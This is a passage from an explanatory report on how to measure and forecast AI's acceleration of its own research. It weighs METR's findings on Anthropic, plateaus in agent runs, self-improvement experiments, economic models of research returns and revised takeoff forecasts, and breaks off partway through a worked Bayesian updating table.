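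Benchmark results are also hard to interpret because developers can train for the kinds of task an index contains. METR acknowledged that such overfitting may have raised its estimate. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also getting harder for public models. All of the detailed evidence comes from one laboratory, which may have adopted AI assistance faster than its competitors or started from further behind.

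### What public discoveries show

If AI were greatly speeding up the search for better algorithms everywhere, records from outside AI companies should show it. For *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), published in August, METR used AI agents to collect histories of discoveries in three areas and looked for a change of pace around January 2026.

Reports of software vulnerabilities rose sharply. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI found at least 18 of those 39. The number that attackers exploited grew much more slowly, though exploitation often comes months after disclosure. Mathematics had probably sped up too, but METR found this difficult to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to a large preprint server almost doubled between January and July, but this count doesn't measure how valuable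 the papers were.

Optimisation is the most relevant area because it is closest to algorithmic efficiency. METR followed seven records, including the NanoGPT speedrun, and none showed a clear acceleration. The chess engine Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, with no recent change in that rate, and the only contribution credited to a language model was a 0.6 percent speed improvement. Gurobi, a commercial program for solving planning problems, gained 8 to 13 percent in each of the three yearly releases before its latest, which gained 0.6 percent. In a contest to train a small image classifier, an AI system cut the record time by about 23 percent, but people had made gains of that size before.

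These results don't contradict a doubling at Anthropic. AI companies spend far more on AI labour than the volunteers behind most of these records, and they have better models. They also keep many of their discoveries secret, and some limit what outsiders can do with the public versions of their models. Anthropic, for example, restricts how well Claude Fable 5 can help with building frontier language models. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both reported efficiency gains found by their own AI systems, though the published examples are modest, such as a 1 percent cut in the training time of Google's Gemini models.

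Still, METR was puzzled that the public records had not moved. In January 2026 a research team had used a simple model and very little compute to improve on the best known results in all five optimisation problems it tried, which suggested that such gains required few resources. METR offers several possible reasons, including that people have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities than to improve algorithms, and that models may be better at some kinds of search than others. If the second reason is the main one, a rise in AI's general ability to make discoveries would be a poor guide to how much it speeds up AI research.

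## Why short agent runs and multi-year records measure different things

Agents working on a single task often make most of their progress within days, but language-model training has kept getting more efficient for over a decade. These findings are compatible because an agent run measures how much progress one fixed model can make on one task, while the multi-year record covers a whole field in which people replaced the models, the chips and many of the ideas.

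| | Agent runs | Multi-year records |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Hours to about four weeks | About a decade |
| Size of the models that researchers or agents try to improve | Mostly small, such as 124 million parameters in the NanoGPT speedrun | Up to the largest of their time |
| Input | Edits, experiments, or money spent on tokens and chips | Researchers and their compute |
| Output | Benchmark scores, training time or training steps | Training compute saved |
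| Does the base model change? | No | Yes, many times |
| Ceiling on the score | 100 percent on most benchmarks, none nearby for training time | None nearby |
| Ideas from outside | Few, beyond what the model already knows or can look up | Many, from universities, competitors and other fields |

The input to a short run is easy to miscount, as an eight-day experiment shows. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an agent for machine-learning and programming research. The system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The final agent matched or beat the production agent of the researchers' company, Weco AI, on four benchmarks not used in the run.

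The eight-day AIDE² run relied on much of the work people had done over two years to develop the production agent. It started from a simplified version of an earlier Weco agent, and the production agent itself proposed every rewrite. Two years is about 90 times as long as eight days, but that ratio doesn't show how much faster AIDE² did the same work.

Outside ideas can also change the slope of a curve. In the early months of the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants mostly used techniques that other researchers had already developed, and each 1% gain cost about $200 of the contestants' labour. Since early 2025, most of the ideas have been original, and each 1% gain has cost about $2,500. METR (2026) also estimates that original changes took roughly eight times as much effort per 1% gain as copied ones.

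An agent that starts from a simple program is in a similar position to the early contestants. Its first gains come largely from techniques its model learned in training, and progress slows once it has applied them. A whole field can keep gaining new ideas, including some from other fields. For example, residual connections, which pass information around a layer of a network, became popular through work on computer vision, and language models now rely on them.

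### Which quantity each kind of evidence informs

Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three terms, and no single kind of evidence measures all of them.

| Evidence | What it informs |
|---|---|
| Multi-year records of efficiency and research effort | Returns to research, r = λ/β |
| Uplift trials and surveys, repeated over time | Response of research effort to AI capability |
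| Benchmark scores compared with training compute | Response of capability to algorithmic efficiency |
| Agent runs with a fixed base model | Short-run gains from spending more on one model, and how soon they run out on one task |
| METR's review of Anthropic | Speed of the whole process while staff and compute are still growing |

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough attempt to combine the three terms, setting r at 1 and using benchmark data to estimate how capability responds to efficiency. Their estimate implies that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For progress to accelerate, those 4.5 points would have to more than double research effort, so each point would have to add roughly 15 percent.

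Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly benefit engineers. If uplift has since reached the fourfold figure Anthropic's staff reported, each point has raised it by about 9 percent. Doubling efficiency would then raise research effort only about 1.5-fold.

This calculation is fragile. The fourfold figure refers to a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and is probably too high. It also measures how much AI helps people, whose labour is only one part of research effort. In the other direction, 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think each point of capability now adds more than it used to.

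Agent runs don't enter the calculation, but they help with a related question. AI companies can speed up research by using better models, or by making existing models cheaper to run and using more of them. METR's agents made little further progress on the speedrun after the first few thousand dollars of spending, and Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that running more of the same model currently adds little. If it added nothing, making models cheaper to run would no longer speed up research, but better models still could.

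### "Agent runs plateau, so research returns diminish fast"

This argument has three premises:

1. An agent's progress slows as it spends more on a task.
2. It slows because good ideas for the task are running out.
3. AI research as a whole will run out of ideas in the same way.

Progress slows in nearly all long runs, although the newest models can keep improving for days. The evidence that it slows because ideas are running out is much weaker. A score may also flatten because it is close to 100 percent, or because the fixed base model can't carry out the ideas that remain.

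People worked on the same speedrun task as the agents, so the two can be compared directly. The effort people needed for each one percent gain hardly rose while training time halved, and by July 2026 the public record was ahead of the agents' final programs. The agents evidently missed good ideas that were still available.

Even a slowdown in the work of people and agents together would be hard to interpret. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that, in 401 software development sessions, programmers and their AI tools changed less code with each successive commit, or saved set of changes. But 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools showed the same pattern, perhaps because people do the largest part of a job first.

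A plateau on one task also doesn't show that AI research as a whole will plateau. Each agent in the apple-picking model stalls, but Cunningham and Shetty still expect total progress to look smooth, because companies often release new AI models, people's discoveries create new openings for agents, and agents help people with their own work. Every run could therefore plateau while the field kept a steady pace or even accelerated.

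The evidence still supports the weaker claim that running a current agent for longer is often a poor substitute for using a better model. This matters for forecasts that treat many AI copies as equivalent to many researchers.

### "Agents improve themselves, so gains compound"

The opposite argument needs four premises:

1. Agents that rewrite their own code perform better afterwards.
2. An agent that performs better is also better at improving agents.
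3. These gains are large enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding more.
4. The same process improves base models as well as scaffolds.

AIDE²'s gains carried over to a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the tasks it used to judge its agents, which is good evidence that performance improves. Two of its improved agents found the same kind of change to the forecasting program on every attempt, while the starting agent and the production agent each found a comparable change at most once in three attempts.

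It is much less clear that better agents are better at improving agents. In the Darwin and Huxley experiments, an agent's score only weakly predicted how good its descendants would be. AIDE²'s main run couldn't test this, because the production agent proposed every rewrite. Srikanth and colleagues later put an improved agent in that role. It found further improvements, but the results were noisy and repeats were expensive, so they couldn't tell whether it was better at this than the production agent.

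A series of new best scores isn't evidence of compounding either. Suppose a run produces 100 agents whose scores are random draws from the same distribution, so that nothing is learned along the way. The second agent has a one in two chance of setting a new record, the third has a one in three chance, and so on. The expected number of new records is:

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 = 4.2

Srikanth and colleagues' three runs accepted seven, four and two rewrites, an average of 4.3. The gains held up on outside benchmarks, which suggests they weren't luck, but the number of accepted rewrites alone doesn't show whether the improvements compounded or came from repeated search.

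To test whether gains outweigh the growing difficulty, researchers would have to follow them from one generation of models to the next. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts this in terms of a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for diseases:

reproduction number = χ · a / σ

Here a is how strongly an improvement in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. (This σ is unrelated to the elasticity of substitution.) A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if the full expression is above 1, and its effect fades if the expression is below 1.

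When research is fast compared with the length of a cycle, each cycle multiplies the effect of an initial improvement by roughly the reproduction number. Over ten cycles, the effect grows 2.6-fold if that number is 1.1 and shrinks to about a third if it is 0.9. An eight-day run with fixed base models doesn't complete one cycle, and even after a full cycle the two cases would be hard to tell apart.

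Burtsev also points out that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplification. Extra staff and chips can produce rapid progress even when the reproduction number is below 1, and when it is above 1, the effect may at first look like an ordinary speed-up.

The premise about base models is the least supported. AIDE² kept the same base models throughout, using Claude Opus 4.7 to propose rewrites and Gemini 3 Flash to run the agents. In other experiments, agents have found improvements to training code, but those improvements weren't used to build the agents' own successors.

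### Ho and Whitfill's case for experiments

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI that researchers had already learned most of what they could from theory and existing data. Their own forecast, for example, depends on an assumption about compute. Tadepalli reports that they put r at 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision, both above the threshold, when they measured research effort by the number of published papers. Ho and Whitfill then noted that if compute for experiments stays fixed and accounts for two thirds of research input, returns fall to a third of those values, or about 0.6 and 0.4, both below the threshold.

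They also doubted that better records would be enough, because measures of research effort leave out useful work done elsewhere and the standard equation was not designed for such rapid growth in research inputs. Experiments would let researchers change one input at a time, and Ho and Whitfill suggested three:

- Train models with different combinations of data and algorithms to find out how much progress comes from each.
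- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they innovate.
- Test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

They didn't expect these experiments to settle the debate. Only a few companies can afford to test an algorithm at frontier scale, and even clean results could mislead if the equation behind the analysis is wrong.

The apple-picking model suggests a deeper objection. Current agents can't carry out the whole research process without people, so they will run into diminishing returns whatever the returns would be after full automation. Agents might stall in an experiment today, and a later generation that could do the whole process might still set off a rapid takeoff. On this view, experiments now are mainly useful as practice, so that AI companies can repeat them quickly and cheaply when the results matter more.

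The objection is right about experiments that measure how far current agents get by themselves, but it is much weaker against Ho and Whitfill's three proposals. People could carry out all three without AI help, and what researchers learn about the value of data or the reliability of small experiments should remain useful after automation. Random compute budgets are a partial exception, because AI researchers might need more or less compute than people do.

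Tadepalli gives a different reply, using a model in which AI's share of research tasks approaches 100 percent but never reaches it. Progress can still accelerate if that share grows fast enough and AI also gets cheaper to run. Researchers can already estimate both rates. Using METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of that length automates about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people.

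He turns each rate into a return to research effort, and both returns have to exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. His central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks AI can do and 1.07 for its efficiency on those tasks. The 95 percent intervals are wide, running from 0.60 to 8.22 for range and from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency.

This reply works only if automation keeps advancing at a steady pace. Tadepalli assumes that the tasks AI can't yet do are longer versions of those it can, and that long tasks follow the same statistical pattern as the 96 in his sample. If AI remained unable to do some essential part of research, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing, progress would stall despite the trend. If AI then mastered that part suddenly, progress could jump. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 99 percent of the work instantly, researchers would be at most 100 times as fast, and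 automating the last one percent would remove that limit.

Experiments before full automation can therefore show whether the remaining human work is shrinking steadily, but they can't rule out a jump at the end.

### Varying labour and compute at random

Ordinary records of agent runs can't show the effect of using more compute, because agents partly choose how much to use. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), runs that used more of their compute budget scored higher, even with the same agent and model (a correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs). But an agent may continue because its search is going well. The 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the budget still completed all 40 of the experiments they could count towards their score, using methods that needed less compute.

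Assigning budgets at random would solve this problem. *RSIGym* (2026) describes an environment in which researchers could do this. The environment charges an agent for everything it does, including generating data, training models and testing them, and stops the agent when the money runs out. Researchers can change the total budget while keeping everything else the same.

A single total still mixes labour with compute. *TasteVal* (2026) keeps them further apart. One agent decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, and a separate agent writes and runs the code. The first agent has 40 hours of computing time on one H100 chip and up to 120 hours in total to get the best score. Researchers could vary the chip hours and the number or quality of the agents making decisions to see how well more thinking makes up for fewer experiments.

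The changes would have to be large. The table uses Whitfill and Wu's formula, with equal weights on labour and compute, to show how much research effort grows when labour increases but compute stays fixed.

| Increase in labour | Strong complements (elasticity 0.5) | Elasticity 1 | Substitutes (elasticity 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |

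These cases imply very different takeoffs, but doubling a team would barely distinguish them. Cunningham and colleagues' proposal to ask managers what they could do with twice the researchers has the same problem. A hundredfold increase in labour would distinguish the cases clearly, and AI is the only practical way to get that much labour.

Short experiments could also measure λ, which the historical record can't separate from β. Researchers could give one group of agents ten times as many members as another but only a tenth of the time. The total effort is the same, and neither group makes enough progress for ideas to get much harder to find. The research production law then gives:

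progress of the larger group / progress of the smaller group = 10^(λ−1)

If λ is 0.7, the larger group makes half as much progress, and if λ is 0.35, it makes about a fifth as much. Since β = λ/r, combining λ with an estimate of r from the multi-year record would give β, and therefore how sharply progress would speed up or slow down.

Copies of one model may duplicate each other's ideas more than different people do, so λ may be lower for agents than for a human workforce. The value of λ may also change over time. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasters need to know both how quickly technology increases the amount of research effort and how quickly it improves our ability to use large amounts of that effort at once.

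### Repeating one task across generations of models

Running every new model on the same task from the same starting point would show how much further each generation gets before it stalls. METR's comparison of six models on the speedrun is a small example. To connect such results to takeoff, researchers would also have to estimate how much the improvements found by one generation help to build the next.

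Choosing a task is difficult. METR recommends one that resembles frontier research, has a clear measure of success, shows fairly regular improvement and takes few resources to check, with some record of the resources people have used to make progress. The starting point also has to be free of earlier agents' improvements but unfamiliar to the models, which is hard to achieve with public records. A company could avoid this problem by keeping a set of private tasks, never training models on them and never using agents' solutions as new starting points.

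Better scaffolds make it harder to compare generations of models. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose keeping the model fixed and adding parts of the scaffold one at a time, then measuring both the gain from each round of revision and how many tasks the agent can solve at least once in many attempts. Repeating this with several generations of models would separate improvements in the model from those in the scaffold.

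Researchers could also test compounding directly by taking an early, a middle and a late agent from a self-improvement run and having each improve the same new program on the same budget. If self-improvement makes agents better improvers, the late agent should do best. The comparison would need many repeats, because differences between improvers were too noisy to measure in Srikanth and colleagues' experiment.

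### Testing whether small-scale finds hold at larger scale

Agents' discoveries in small training runs are evidence about frontier research only if they still work in larger ones. In *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), agents searched for better ways to train a language model using ten-minute training runs. The researchers then tested the resulting programs in hour-long runs. After 30 minutes, one program had matched the quality that the standard program took about 46 minutes to reach, which is roughly a third less time. The advantage didn't last indefinitely. The longer runs were also only six times the length of the originals, and frontier training runs use many orders of magnitude more compute.

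Small experiments may also be unreliable because researchers don't tune them enough. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters, trying many values for settings such as the learning rate. About 8 percent of the settings came close to the best result for the smallest models, compared with 28 percent for models with 134 million parameters. A design can therefore look worse than a rival in a small experiment because researchers chose poor settings for it.

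The number of settings tried also affects forecasts of larger models. When Lourie and colleagues tried only four settings at each model size, they found no clear relationship between size and performance. With 256 settings, they could use models of up to 34 million parameters to predict the performance of larger ones quite accurately. Such a thorough search is practical because the smallest models train in under an hour on one chip. The researchers then correctly identified which of two common transformer designs works better as models grow, a question that had once taken the field years to settle.

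These results are some evidence that researchers can make progress without many large experiments. Whitfill and Wu's model includes a factor for this. If an experiment with a thousandth of a leading model's training compute is as informative as a full-scale one, researchers can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. That raises the limit on research effort, but to remove it, researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of a leading model's training compute.

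Lourie and colleagues also warn that small errors grow when researchers extrapolate exact losses. They add that research on data probably needs different methods, which matters because data may account for much of historical progress. A direct test would take the data and algorithmic improvements that agents find in small runs and train models with and without them at several larger sizes, tuning the old and new methods equally carefully. The share of the efficiency gain that remains at each size would show how much to discount the agents' results before comparing them with multi-year gains.

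## Which evidence should move takeoff forecasts

Forecasting takeoff means turning estimates of returns, uplift and laboratory speed-ups into a date or a probability. The method largely determines which evidence matters. For example, a simulation that starts at full automation depends on r, while an extrapolation from today's research depends on how fast uplift is growing.

### Simulating progress after full automation

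Davidson and Houlden start their simulation at the moment when AI takes over all the research at one developer. They assume that the developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and that its stock of chips then stops growing. The simulation advances by one doubling of software at a time:

length of next doubling = length of current doubling × 2^(p · (1/r − 1))

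Here p measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work in parallel. It combines λ with the weight of labour in research. After each doubling, r falls slightly, and it reaches zero when software reaches its ultimate limits. Davidson and Houlden run the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
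| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Tenfold improvements left before the limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Response to parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden base their estimate of the initial speed-up partly on surveys and partly on a simple economic model. In that model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15. Five AI researchers' survey answers imply a speed-up of 10 or 28, depending on how the question was framed. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

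The distance to the limits is the least certain input. The estimate starts from a guess that training the first fully automated researchers will take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning. It then adds the gains that might be possible beyond the human brain, such as those from better data and from learning rules that biology can't use.

In about 57 percent of the simulation's runs, AI makes at least three years of progress at recent rates within one year, and in 18 percent it makes at least ten. The simulation holds compute fixed, and compute accounted for about half of past progress, so software has to improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of progress in one.

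The headline one-year forecast mostly reflects the assumed size of the initial speed-up. If progress kept a constant pace after that speed-up, as it would with r fixed at 1, three years of progress in one would need an initial speed-up of at least 6, and ten years would need at least 20. Under the assumed distribution, these have probabilities of 60 and 17 percent, almost the same as in the full simulation, because the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out.

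Returns to AI research matter more for short bursts of progress. In 41 percent of the simulation's runs, three years of progress happen within four months, but that share would be only 21 percent if the pace were constant. Better evidence about r should therefore change forecasts of how sharp a takeoff becomes more than forecasts of whether its first year is fast.

METR's review of Anthropic is also evidence about the first jump. If AI has already made overall progress 1.8 times as fast, and software supplies half of normal progress, then software is improving about 2.6 times as fast as before. Full automation should presumably speed up software at least that much. Ruling out speed-ups below 2.6 modestly raises the chance of a speed-up above 6, from 60 to 67 percent.

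Two assumptions could make the simulation overestimate speed. It treats research labour and compute for experiments as moderately good substitutes, with an elasticity of 1. If the two are strong complements, the first jump would be much smaller. The main version also ignores the time needed to train each new model, a delay that Ord considers pivotal. Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which some of the gains go towards shortening training runs, and their broad conclusion held, though they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

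### How much research each point of capability has to add

Cunningham and colleagues ask a different question, which is whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They set r at 1 and estimate that multiplying efficiency by e, or about 2.7, adds 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Their condition then becomes:

1 × (proportional rise in research effort per point) × 6.5 > 1

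Each point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. The threshold would be about 10 percent if r were 1.5 and about 26 percent if r were 0.6.

The fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring, spread over 16 ECI points, falls short of this:

ln(4) / 16 = 0.087, or about 9 percent per point

Multiplying 0.087 by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56, where 1 is the threshold. Even this is probably too high, because labour is only one input to research. If labour and experimental compute have equal weight, research effort rises only with the square root of labour, which halves the figure.

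Later evidence allows a rough update. Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index have risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, and the uplift staff reported in informal polls reached twelvefold in October 2026. The last row of the table assumes no uplift a year earlier, so its figures are too high.

| Uplift and gain in capability | Rise per point | Loop strength | Loop strength if labour has half the weight |
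|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold over 16 points (upper median answer on value in METR's survey) | 4% | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 2.83-fold over 16 points (Kwa's simplest estimate) | 7% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 4-fold over 16 points (Anthropic's spring poll) | 9% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 12-fold over 29 points (Anthropic's October polls) | 9% | 0.56 | 0.28 |

The twelvefold and fourfold figures give the same loop strength because capability also rose much more in the twelvefold case. All the estimates are below 1, but they are averages, and the newest points probably add more than the average. Chan and colleagues likewise think AI has not yet passed the threshold but newer systems are probably approaching it.

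The faster rise in scores also casts doubt on the figure of 6.5 for the response of capability to effective compute. At the old pace of 15 points a year, 6.5 implies that effective compute grew tenfold a year, which matches the usual estimate. At 29 points a year, it implies growth of almost 90-fold. Either effective compute is growing that fast or points have become easier to gain. If effective compute is still growing only tenfold a year, the response is about 12.6, and the threshold falls to 8 percent per point. A twelvefold uplift would then just pass the threshold if labour were the only input, but not if labour had half the weight.

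This calculation is therefore a reason to doubt that AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. It is much weaker evidence about 2027, because any of the three terms could change within a few months.

### Why the weaker of two returns decides

A single loop strength hides the difference between smarter models and extra copies of the old one, which Tadepalli's model keeps apart. Write L for human research labour, X for the labour that AI supplies, measured in equivalent researchers, and α (alpha) for the share of tasks AI can do. Research output can't exceed either of these limits:

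L + X

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

The parameter σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research output at most 5.9-fold, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do almost all the tasks but the chips can run only as many AI researchers as there are people, output can at most double.

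For acceleration to continue with human labour and chips fixed, both limits have to rise quickly enough. Tadepalli expresses each as a return:

efficiency return = growth rate of AI's output per unit of compute / growth rate of research effort

capability return = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research effort)

The values for efficiency (1.07) and capability (3.45) both have to exceed 1, so the smaller one, efficiency, is the limit. A forecaster who raised the capability value to 10 because of new benchmark results would have no reason to expect a stronger acceleration in the long run, because efficiency would still be the limit.

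Efficiency in this model refers to the computation needed to run AI, whereas most historical estimates of r use the computation needed to train it. Tadepalli's main source is a study of prices for open models, which found that, after subtracting hardware improvements, the computation needed to reach a fixed score on difficult science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year. He combines this estimate with three based on training, which lowers the rate to about 2.5-fold a year.

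Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges that cover the published evidence. In 49 percent of them, both returns exceeded 1. In another 37 percent, only the capability return exceeded 1, and in 7 percent, only the efficiency return did. He warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the input ranges reflect disagreement between studies and the data come from a period before AI did much of the research.

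Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the variance in the model's outcome, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85 percent of the fastest fifth did. In this model, a good new estimate of efficiency progress should therefore change a forecast more than another record on a test of long tasks.

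The model leaves out compute for experiments. If compute had half the weight in research, an efficiency return of 1.07 would fall to about 0.5. In the other direction, the model can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgement, because AI that chose research projects better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task. In the model, some human work also always remains, so it is unsuited to the period after full automation that Davidson and Houlden simulate.

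### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within a week of METR's report. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had shortened the group's timelines only slightly. The group's favoured method at the time was to estimate how quickly coding uplift minus 1 doubles, then extrapolate until AI could replace a company's software engineers. For example, if uplift is 2 today and the excess over 1 doubles every six months, uplift reaches 3 after six months, 5 after a year and 9 after eighteen months.

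By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means that a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

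Lifland and colleagues first estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, based on METR's doubling, about 80 percent of which was attributed to AI. That is close to 2^0.8, or four fifths of a doubling on a logarithmic scale.

They then used their existing model, which generates many possible histories of AI progress from different parameter values. They kept those values but discarded every history that didn't match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. In the remaining histories, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May made the median date later, because it ruled out some of the histories in which progress was accelerating most sharply.

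Before the report, even the most aggressive version of the model put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4 percent, so the filtered forecast comes from a small and unusual set of histories. The forecast also treats 1.7 as a fact. Suppose instead that a report like METR's would be five times as likely if AI had caused such a speed-up as if it hadn't. A prior probability of 4 percent would then rise only to 17 percent. If the report were 20 times as likely, the probability would rise to 45 percent.

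A surprise this large could also mean that the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and reached no strong conclusion. They didn't rely on the filter alone, however, and compared it with simpler extrapolations:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Existing model, filtered to match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste (skill at choosing what to try), continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
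| Growth in the extra uplift per ECI point, continued in a straight line | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation, extrapolated | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift, continued exponentially | Mid-2028 |

Several of these methods depend on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. The third method extrapolates the same quantity that Cunningham and colleagues compare with their threshold. It gives the earlier date if AI had no meaningful effect on research a year ago, because all of the uplift must then have appeared within twelve months. The forecast therefore varies by five months depending on how much uplift AI provided a year ago.

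Other forecasters reacted similarly. Cotra found that a naive extrapolation of METR's result leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to expect superintelligence to take most of a decade or more, and now expects it by 2030. METR's report was part of his evidence, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) puts particular weight on mathematics. AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields, but have shown little sign that they can ask deep new questions. Patel argues that this weakness matters less in AI research, because companies want methods that work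 and have rarely needed new theory. He thinks much progress could come from trying many known ideas in new combinations.

Patel's argument is a good reason to expect AI to do a larger share of research tasks, which Tadepalli already considers the less likely bottleneck. It is weaker evidence that getting results will take few resources, because checking a training method may require a large experiment, while checking a proof takes little compute. METR also found no clear acceleration in the public optimisation records it followed up to August 2026, although AI was already solving hard mathematical problems.

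### The sceptics' replies

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the feedback loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very rapid AI progress but no sudden explosion. He points out that success on benchmarks doesn't carry over fully to real research, that good ideas get harder to find, and that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. Researchers may need better AI just to keep progress from slowing.

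Naam uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues, in which a loop that is five to ten times too weak has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. If r is 1, that strength implies that AI raised total research effort only 1.3- to 1.6-fold over 16 ECI points. This estimate is low but not unreasonable, since a twofold labour uplift would raise total effort 1.4-fold if labour had half the weight.

METR's report, published six weeks later, undermines one of Naam's supporting claims, that there were no signs of acceleration, but it doesn't refute his main claim. Anthropic's staff and compute were growing throughout, so progress could speed up even if the loop was too weak to sustain an acceleration on its own. Naam's figure is compatible with the measured doubling if much of the doubling came from extra experiments, new training methods or a one-off benefit from coding agents, but the two are hard to reconcile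 if AI labour caused nearly all of it. Naam notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings but had become more doubtful by late November. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli 2026) replies directly to the AI Futures Project. He objects that the report concerns only the automation of AI research. Getting from there to AI that beats experts in every field may require data from outside AI research, which could take a long time to collect. METR's findings give someone who already expected this obstacle no new evidence about it.

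Tadepalli also doubts the large uplift figures. In his earlier analysis, he used a sevenfold speed-up of researchers' work to explain the acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress depends on labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, implies that a company with such an uplift should be willing to give up 91 percent of its experiment compute to keep its AI. Tadepalli thinks few researchers would agree to that.

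OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind. The median answer was that they would give up 30 percent of their team's compute to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. In the same formula, the equivalent labour uplift is:

(1 / 0.7)^(0.45 / 0.55) = 1.34

This answer understates the benefit of AI because the alternative was an older model rather than no AI. But the comparison between models is still relevant, because a feedback loop depends on how much each new generation adds. In Greenblatt's formula, being willing to give up 30 percent of compute for the newer AI implies that it raised total research effort by about 17 percent. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold requires almost that large an increase for each ECI point, and several months of progress adds many points, so the gain falls short of the threshold. The answer is still an opinion about a hypothetical trade, and it comes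 from a different company than the one METR studied.

Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind recently caught up in public models even though its reported research automation looks more like OpenAI's than like Anthropic's. If AI uplift were now decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. This suggests that uplift is not yet decisive, but DeepMind might have caught up for other reasons, and its competitors may still have a large lead in models they haven't released.

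### A worked example of updating a forecast

Bayes' rule offers a way to compare these kinds of evidence. A forecaster starts with the odds of a fast takeoff and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if takeoff will be fast / chance of seeing it if not)

METR (2025) asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, how likely it was that effective compute would start growing three times as fast by 2029. The experts' median estimate was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. These estimates serve as a starting point, but the likelihoods in the following table are invented to illustrate the method.

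| Evidence | Chance if fast | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes | 8% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent plateaus on one task | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 18% | 7% |
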